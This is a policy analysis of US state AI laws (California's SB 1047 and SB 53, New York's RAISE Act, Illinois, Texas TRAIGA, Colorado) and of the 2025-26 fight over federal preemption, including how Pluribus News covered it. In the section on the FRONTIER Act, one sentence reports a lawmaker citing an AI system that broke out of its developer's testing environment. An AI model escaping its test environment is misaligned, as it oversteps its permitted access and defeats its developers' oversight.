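California's frontier law addresses a different danger, that a very capable model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Sen. Scott Wiener's first bill on the subject, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required companies to test these models for safety and to be able to shut them off in an emergency (MPR News, 2024). Developers would have submitted safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

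Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that regulation should be left to the federal government and that the bill would drive companies out of California. Wiener told reporters it was a "reasonable, light-touch bill" that wouldn't impede innovation, according to Fortune (2024).

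Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. State Sen. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions, given "Congress's continuing paralysis". Wilson also relies on the premise that Congress is gridlocked, which was Wiener's reason for acting in Sacramento.

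Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which differed from the earlier bill in what companies had to do and how much they stood to lose. The new law still singles out the largest models, so his objection to regulating by size can't explain why he changed his mind.

SB 53 puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", a category with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as a model killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, as United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* explains. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours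 if someone is in imminent danger, according to Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The law, which also protects whistleblowers, took effect on January 1, 2026.

This version passed for several reasons. After the veto, Newsom had commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, and Wiener based the new bill on its recommendations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law as a step back from regulating how companies operate to requiring transparency and reporting. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener pointed out that the companies had already voluntarily promised much of what it required. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

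Legislators also weakened the bill late, and one of its sponsors said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and made risk assessments of models used only inside a company confidential. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The loss of protection for contractors may matter more, because the Center for AI Safety expects the state to depend on whistleblowers to learn whether companies are complying.

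Pluribus News covered SB 53 partly as a story about lobbying. Pluribus News' *Minnesota to hold special session on guns after church attack* (2025), a September newsletter, led with the super PACs raising money against state AI rules, then listed SB 53 among the bills still moving through the California legislature.

### The same text in New York and Illinois

New York's version started out tougher. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill* described a draft of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat with a master's degree in computer science. The draft would have required annual outside audits and safeguards against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and fines could reach 5% of that cost, or 15% for repeat violations. The maximum fine for a first violation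 would therefore have been at least $5 million.

Pluribus News stressed that Bores had answered critics of SB 1047 by dropping the kill switch, exempting universities and adding protection for smaller companies. It also quoted him as saying the bill was meant to reduce the chance that AI "kills us all".

In December 2025, Gov. Kathy Hochul replaced most of the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the act that month after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. One remaining difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident after they determine that one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

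Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Gov. JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law has the same $500 million threshold for its heaviest duties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It also restores a requirement from Bores's draft for outside audits, which no other state requires. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and begin the audits.

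Two big states, New York and Illinois, had copied California's law within ten months, about the speed Wilson describes. Their doing so is the clearest answer so far to the complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the New York law "harmonizes directly with existing rules", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three laws a de facto national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026).

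SB 53 even allows for the last step in Wilson's claim. California can defer to federal incident reporting rules if the federal government adopts ones at least as strict as its own.

### Texas bans intentions

Rep. Giovanni Capriglione's first draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA), filed in December 2024, followed the working group's approach and resembled Colorado's act. Capriglione added an exemption for small businesses and a regulatory sandbox, but free market groups attacked the bill as a "blue-state model that hampers innovation". Biometric Update's *Texas charts independent path on AI regulation, awaits governor's okay* quotes a similar complaint from Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who thought the bill put "bureaucratic hurdles" ahead of progress on fairness. Capriglione told Pluribus News that Texans had valid reasons to demand accountability, including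 biased algorithms and censorship.

A month later he replaced the bill with one that no longer singled out high-risk systems. According to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*, the new bill banned developing AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", and "disparate treatment" alone wouldn't prove intent. Disparate treatment usually means deliberate discrimination, so the outlet probably meant disparate impact, the legal term for a rule that hits one group harder without anyone intending it. The distinction matters because most complaints about biased hiring software concern unintended effects.

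Gov. Greg Abbott signed the act on June 22, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* described its main provisions:

- No one may build or deploy AI that intentionally encourages self-harm, violence or crime.
- No one may build AI with the intent to discriminate against protected groups, or solely to produce sexually explicit content.
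- Government agencies may not use AI for harmful "social scoring" (rating people by their behaviour or characteristics) or to identify people from biometric data without consent, and must tell people when they are dealing with AI.
- Companies can stay in the sandbox for up to 36 months.

The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 per violation, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Companies that substantially comply with a recognised risk framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's, get a safe harbour, according to Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*.

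Pluribus News again called the act "sweeping" and presented it as a possible roadmap for other Republican states. Adam Thierer had praised the March rewrite as a "sensible course correction", but told the outlet that the final bill was still excessive and predicted a court challenge. Capriglione called it the nation's most robust outcome-based framework, which is an odd description because the law's main bans on private companies depend on what a developer intended.

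Other Republican-led states have passed narrower laws. Utah's 2024 AI law puts the burden on deployers by requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asks. Fiefia told Pluribus News that Utah prefers to focus on deployment because it sees the AI race really happening there. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also from 2024, protects a major local industry and has little to do with the rest of the debate. It added a person's voice to the state's existing protection of names and likenesses, so that musicians can sue over AI imitations.

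### One job application under three laws

Suppose a retailer with stores in Denver, Los Angeles and Houston buys a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores them. The scores determine who gets a second interview. A software vendor built the chatbot on another company's frontier model.

| Law | Retailer | Software vendor | Maker of the frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice, explanation of rejections, correction of data, human review, records | Documentation for the retailer, notice of updates, records | Nothing, unless it supplies the model for hiring |
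| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Texas's TRAIGA | No deliberate discrimination | No deliberate discrimination | No deliberate discrimination |

Colorado's new law exempts general chatbots if no one intends them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. This chatbot doesn't qualify, because the vendor designed it to score applicants. If it only scheduled interviews, the law wouldn't apply. The model's maker is exempt if it didn't know the vendor had put its model into a hiring product, but would have to supply documentation if it had marketed the model for that purpose. The 2024 act would also have required the retailer to assess the chatbot's effects, review it every year and tell applicants that they were talking to AI.

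Suppose the chatbot marks applicants down for gaps in their work history and so rejects more women than men, though no one intended this. In Denver, a woman it rejected would get an explanation and could ask for a human review, but the retailer wouldn't have to check whether other women had the same experience. In Los Angeles, SB 53 wouldn't help her, because a biased rejection isn't a catastrophic risk. In Houston, the retailer wouldn't have to tell her about the AI, since that duty falls on government agencies. TRAIGA also doesn't require anyone to make sure that a system isn't producing discriminatory effects, as MultiState's Kim Miller noted in comments quoted by CIO Dive.

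She could still sue under ordinary employment discrimination law in any of the three cities. In Denver, Senate Bill 26-189 would require the court to divide fault between the retailer and the vendor, and it voids any contract clause that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

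## The fight over federal preemption since 2025

Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to stop state AI laws with four different instruments:

- A ban forbids states to enforce their AI laws for a fixed period and puts no federal rules in their place. The House passed one in May 2025, and its leaders tried again that November through the annual defense bill.
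- A funding condition leaves state laws standing but denies federal money to states that enforce them. The Senate turned the House's ban into one in June 2025.
- A national standard sets federal rules for AI companies and overrides state laws on the same subjects. The White House asked Congress for one in March 2026, and a bipartisan group in the House has since introduced a bill.
- An executive order directs federal agencies. Under Trump's order of December 2025, government lawyers can challenge a state law in court and agencies can threaten a state's grants, but the order can't preempt anything by itself.

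Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

### From a ban to a broadband condition

House Republicans put the ban, known as the moratorium, into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which passed the House 215-214 on May 22, 2025. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce for ten years. A late change exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The exemption would probably have spared many laws against deepfakes.

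Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress that month to oppose the moratorium, and 260 state legislators from all 50 states did the same in June. The legislators included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that focuses on AI's harms and risks, coordinated the legislators' letter.

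The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of budget bills, so Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal funding. States would have had to observe a "temporary pause", still ten years long, to get new funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), which pays for internet infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, wanted it made clear that only $500 million in new money was at risk, not the program's full $42.5 billion. Divided equally, that is $10 million a state, which a large state could have gone without.

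### Eight Republicans object

On June 26, with a Senate vote approaching, eight Republican state lawmakers from six states attacked the plan at an online press conference hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* led with their constitutional argument. Sen. Heidi Balderree of Utah said the founders had created the states as "learning laboratories of the nation", so federal interference was a constitutional issue, not just a nuisance. Rep. Dan Knodl of Wisconsin said Congress shouldn't restrict these laboratories, since states could do much of its work for it. The argument is close to Wilson's claim that policy starts in the states, and the lawmakers used it as a reason for Congress to leave states alone.

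The argument is weak as constitutional law. The image of states as laboratories comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, and the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce and override state law when it does. The lawmakers had a better argument, which nobody in the story made. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can preempt state law by regulating private parties but can't simply forbid legislatures to pass laws. A ban with no federal rules attached is closer to what the Court prohibited than a national standard is, although Congress has preempted state rules to deregulate before, as it did with airlines.

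Rep. Brandon Guffey of South Carolina, a lead author of the June letter, warned that children would die if states couldn't regulate AI. He cited a Florida teenager who died by suicide after heavy use of an AI companion. He said that if the moratorium passed, he would pass AI regulations just to challenge it in court. Utah's Doug Fiefia, who spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology". Sen. Bo Watson of Tennessee said AI has a particular impact at the local level.

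Pluribus News added comments from two officials who weren't at the event. Gov. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a Republican and Trump's former press secretary, cited a law on deepfake pornography that she had signed. Maroney warned that states would lose the power to regulate self-driving cars and enforce their privacy laws. In the article's last paragraph, Amy Bos of the trade group NetChoice replied that a pause would give Congress "the room to develop clear, consistent and nationwide policies", but she didn't say what would happen if Congress failed to act during the ten years.

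Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about child safety and privacy laws, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the pause to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed during a 27-hour series of votes, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Blackburn joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to strike the provision. The amendment passed 99-1 on July 1, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

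In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium. It was, but opposition was weaker than the 99-1 margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to strike his own provision once the deal had collapsed. Wilson had correctly expected Congress to drop the moratorium. Rep. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee where the idea began, promised to keep working toward preemption.

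### Super PACs and the defense bill

The industry also prepared to fight in the states. In September 2025, Jenkins reported that Leading the Future, the largest of three new super PACs, had started with $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, two other investors and the AI company Perplexity. It planned to begin in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio. Meta was prepared to put tens of millions of dollars into each of its two PACs, one for California and one for state candidates nationwide. On the other side, the youth-led group Encode AI had a PAC with about $120,000.

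Three of the four states where the super PAC Leading the Future started now have frontier-model laws, so its money didn't stop those bills. It may still affect which legislators are in office to write the next ones. In November the super PAC named its first target, Alex Bores, who led New York's RAISE Act through the legislature and was running for Congress. Its leaders promised to "aggressively oppose" others who followed his example.

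That same week, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans might add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Trump urged them on in a post, demanding "one Federal Standard" and warning that China would otherwise catch up (quoted in Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). But the leaders hadn't published any text, and a ban alone would not have created a federal standard.

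Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a ban on state AI laws, according to NAAG (2025), their national association. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed another letter, which Pluribus News covered in *State legislators say AI preemption would stifle policy innovation*. By early December the ban was out of the defense bill, and the White House turned to an executive order.

### What Trump's order does

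Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to BEAD money not needed for building networks, and the order told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) adds that White House advisers had to draft a national standard for Congress to pass.

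Under the order, the draft for Congress should leave child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI to the states. Those exemptions don't expressly stop the task force from suing over a state child safety law.

*States push back on Trump AI executive order* reported that officials of both parties were condemning the order and in some cases ignoring it. Maroney told Pluribus News that the order "doesn't change my plans" for a 2026 bill on transparency and chatbots. Connecticut enacted a bill covering both in May.

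### Pressure on Republican states

Some Republicans did change their plans. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's "unfixable" bill, according to the letter Axios obtained for *Scoop* (2026). The bill, which would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, died in the Utah Senate. Fiefia still went on to unseat a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

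Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* grouped Utah with Florida and Virginia, where AI bills faltered for more mixed reasons. Florida's Senate approved Gov. Ron DeSantis's AI bill of rights, but the House didn't. Its speaker, Daniel Perez, preferred to let the federal government lead, and he is also a rival of DeSantis. In Virginia, the Democratic majority shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills, partly because it feared losing broadband money.

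The campaign then moved to Louisiana, Missouri and Tennessee. Missouri legislators worried about $900 million in broadband funds. In Tennessee, Sen. Ken Yager supported an amendment that removed the frontier-model rules from his own bill, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Route Fifty's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026) reported that Louisiana dropped several AI bills but kept working on child safety.

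More than 50 Republican state lawmakers asked Trump in March to stop opposing state AI laws, in another letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The White House said it aimed to work with partners on a national framework. Its pressure worked against broad bills in Republican states but was much less effective elsewhere. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Illinois passed its frontier AI law almost unanimously.

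### Lawsuits and money

The administration was slower to carry out the order itself. Three steps due on March 11, including the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, were unfinished or unannounced six weeks later, according to Axios (2026).

The Justice Department has backed Elon Musk's company xAI in court against two states. xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over its 2024 AI act. The department joined two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) counts this as the task force's first win. But Colorado's legislature replaced the act before any court ruled on whether it was lawful, so other states learned little about which laws would survive a challenge.

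In August the Justice Department supported xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The White House had said it wouldn't target laws that protect consumers and children, but Minnesota's ban appears to be such a law.

On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement warning companies that they may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's. Federal law would therefore preempt such a state law where the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal targeted an act Colorado had already voted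 to repeal.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no indication of withholding any funding from states, and no case appears to have come to light since. The same story found no sign that the administration had gone to court against a state AI law, but it overlooked Colorado, where the administration had done so. So far the threat to broadband funds has influenced legislators, but apparently no state has lost any money.

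### From the March framework to the FRONTIER Act

In its framework, published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt conflicting state laws, along with legislation on children, intellectual property and free speech.

In early June, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that it offered no federal framework in exchange. They also feared that companies would use the vague word "development" to attack laws on copyrighted training data or discrimination, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*.

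Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. All three duties already exist in Illinois law, and two of them in California's. In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. They could still regulate deployers, protect minors and enforce general laws. One sponsor, Rep. Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

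Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. After the November elections, Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump could veto such a bill.

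### The arguments for and against

Supporters of preemption first point to the cost of complying with many different state laws. When he signed his order, Trump said AI companies needed one source of approval and couldn't go to 50. The main state laws don't work that way, since Colorado, California and Texas don't require approval before a company releases a product. A more careful version of the argument is that a startup selling nationwide has to study every state's rules and pay lawyers to reconcile them.

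Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, considers this concern legitimate but speculative, because the state laws then in effect placed no significant burden on AI companies. He also says one reason to act early is that rules written for a young technology can be hard to undo. Colorado undid its rules, but it took two years. Some officials who fought the moratorium agree that a single federal law would be better. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, reminded Congress that in 2019 he had called a comprehensive federal privacy law the "first best solution".

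The national market is a much stronger reason for the federal government to regulate frontier models than to regulate how a hospital or landlord uses AI on local people. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule on training affects customers in Texas. Bullock thinks the federal government would ideally take the lead on frontier development for this reason.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the AI race with China "pass/fail". The California Attorney General's Office (2025) answered that the state has both strict technology laws and 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. This is decent evidence that regulation and growth can coexist, but those companies were already established when California's frontier law took effect in 2026. Neither side has measured how much a state AI law slows American developers relative to Chinese ones.

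The main argument against the 2025 moratorium was that it would have preempted state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Bullock compares it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which preempted state laws on "rates, routes, or services" but let states keep their rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and many other matters. By then, governments had regulated air travel for decades and knew what they were giving up. He proposes that Congress preempt only the kinds of state law that it replaces. The FRONTIER Act comes close to doing that, so the objection is much weaker against it than against the moratorium.

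Opponents also argue that states see harms sooner and can respond faster. Supporters of preemption have partly conceded this by exempting child safety, so the remaining dispute is mostly about discrimination and frontier safety. Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, appealed to self-government at a press conference against the June draft, saying people must be able to respond to AI "in real time". But when one large state sets rules for everyone's models, people in other states live under a law they had no vote on. Obernolte and Trahan made a related point in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, praising the states' work as serious but arguing that AI's risks cross state lines.

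Rep. Matsui's office (2025) cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. Polls like this don't settle whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, because a strong federal law would satisfy these respondents as well as 50 state laws would.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, recommended a federal floor a year before Trahan did. A floor would address the fear of having no rules, but it would do little about compliance costs because companies would still have to follow the strictest states' laws. Industry wants a ceiling, and better wording can't resolve that disagreement.

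### Whose side got the space

Pluribus News gave opponents of preemption more space than supporters. The June 26 story quotes seven opponents and one supporter, Bos, at the end. It says that the tech industry, venture capitalists and free market think tanks backed the moratorium, but leaves out their arguments about startups and China. A story about a press conference naturally favours the people who held it, but Pluribus News could have tested the constitutional claim in the lead by calling a supporter.

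Jenkins's super PAC story is more balanced. It quotes the leaders of Leading the Future and a strategist for Meta's national PAC, along with two legislators and two advocacy groups. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26* also includes the criticism that state laws form a patchwork and hurt competitiveness, and quotes Leading the Future and the industry group Chamber of Progress. It quotes legislators first, however, and gives them most of the space.

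The outlet's headlines lean the same way. In them, lawmakers "blast" the moratorium, "urge Congress to reject" it and "push back" on the order. Two of its 2026 stories describe the White House as trying to "squelch" state rules, a disapproving word. By comparison, Bloomberg Government's story on the December order gave Trump's and Bessent's reasons before turning to the critics.

The most likely cause is the outlet's beat. Its sources are state legislators, and most of those who speak up on preemption, whatever their party, want to keep their own powers. Quoting a Republican and a Democrat balances a story on most subjects, but on preemption both may take the same side. Perez, a Republican speaker who wanted the federal government to act first, was a prominent exception. The March 5 edition of Pluribus AM gave his view one sentence, credited to Florida Politics.
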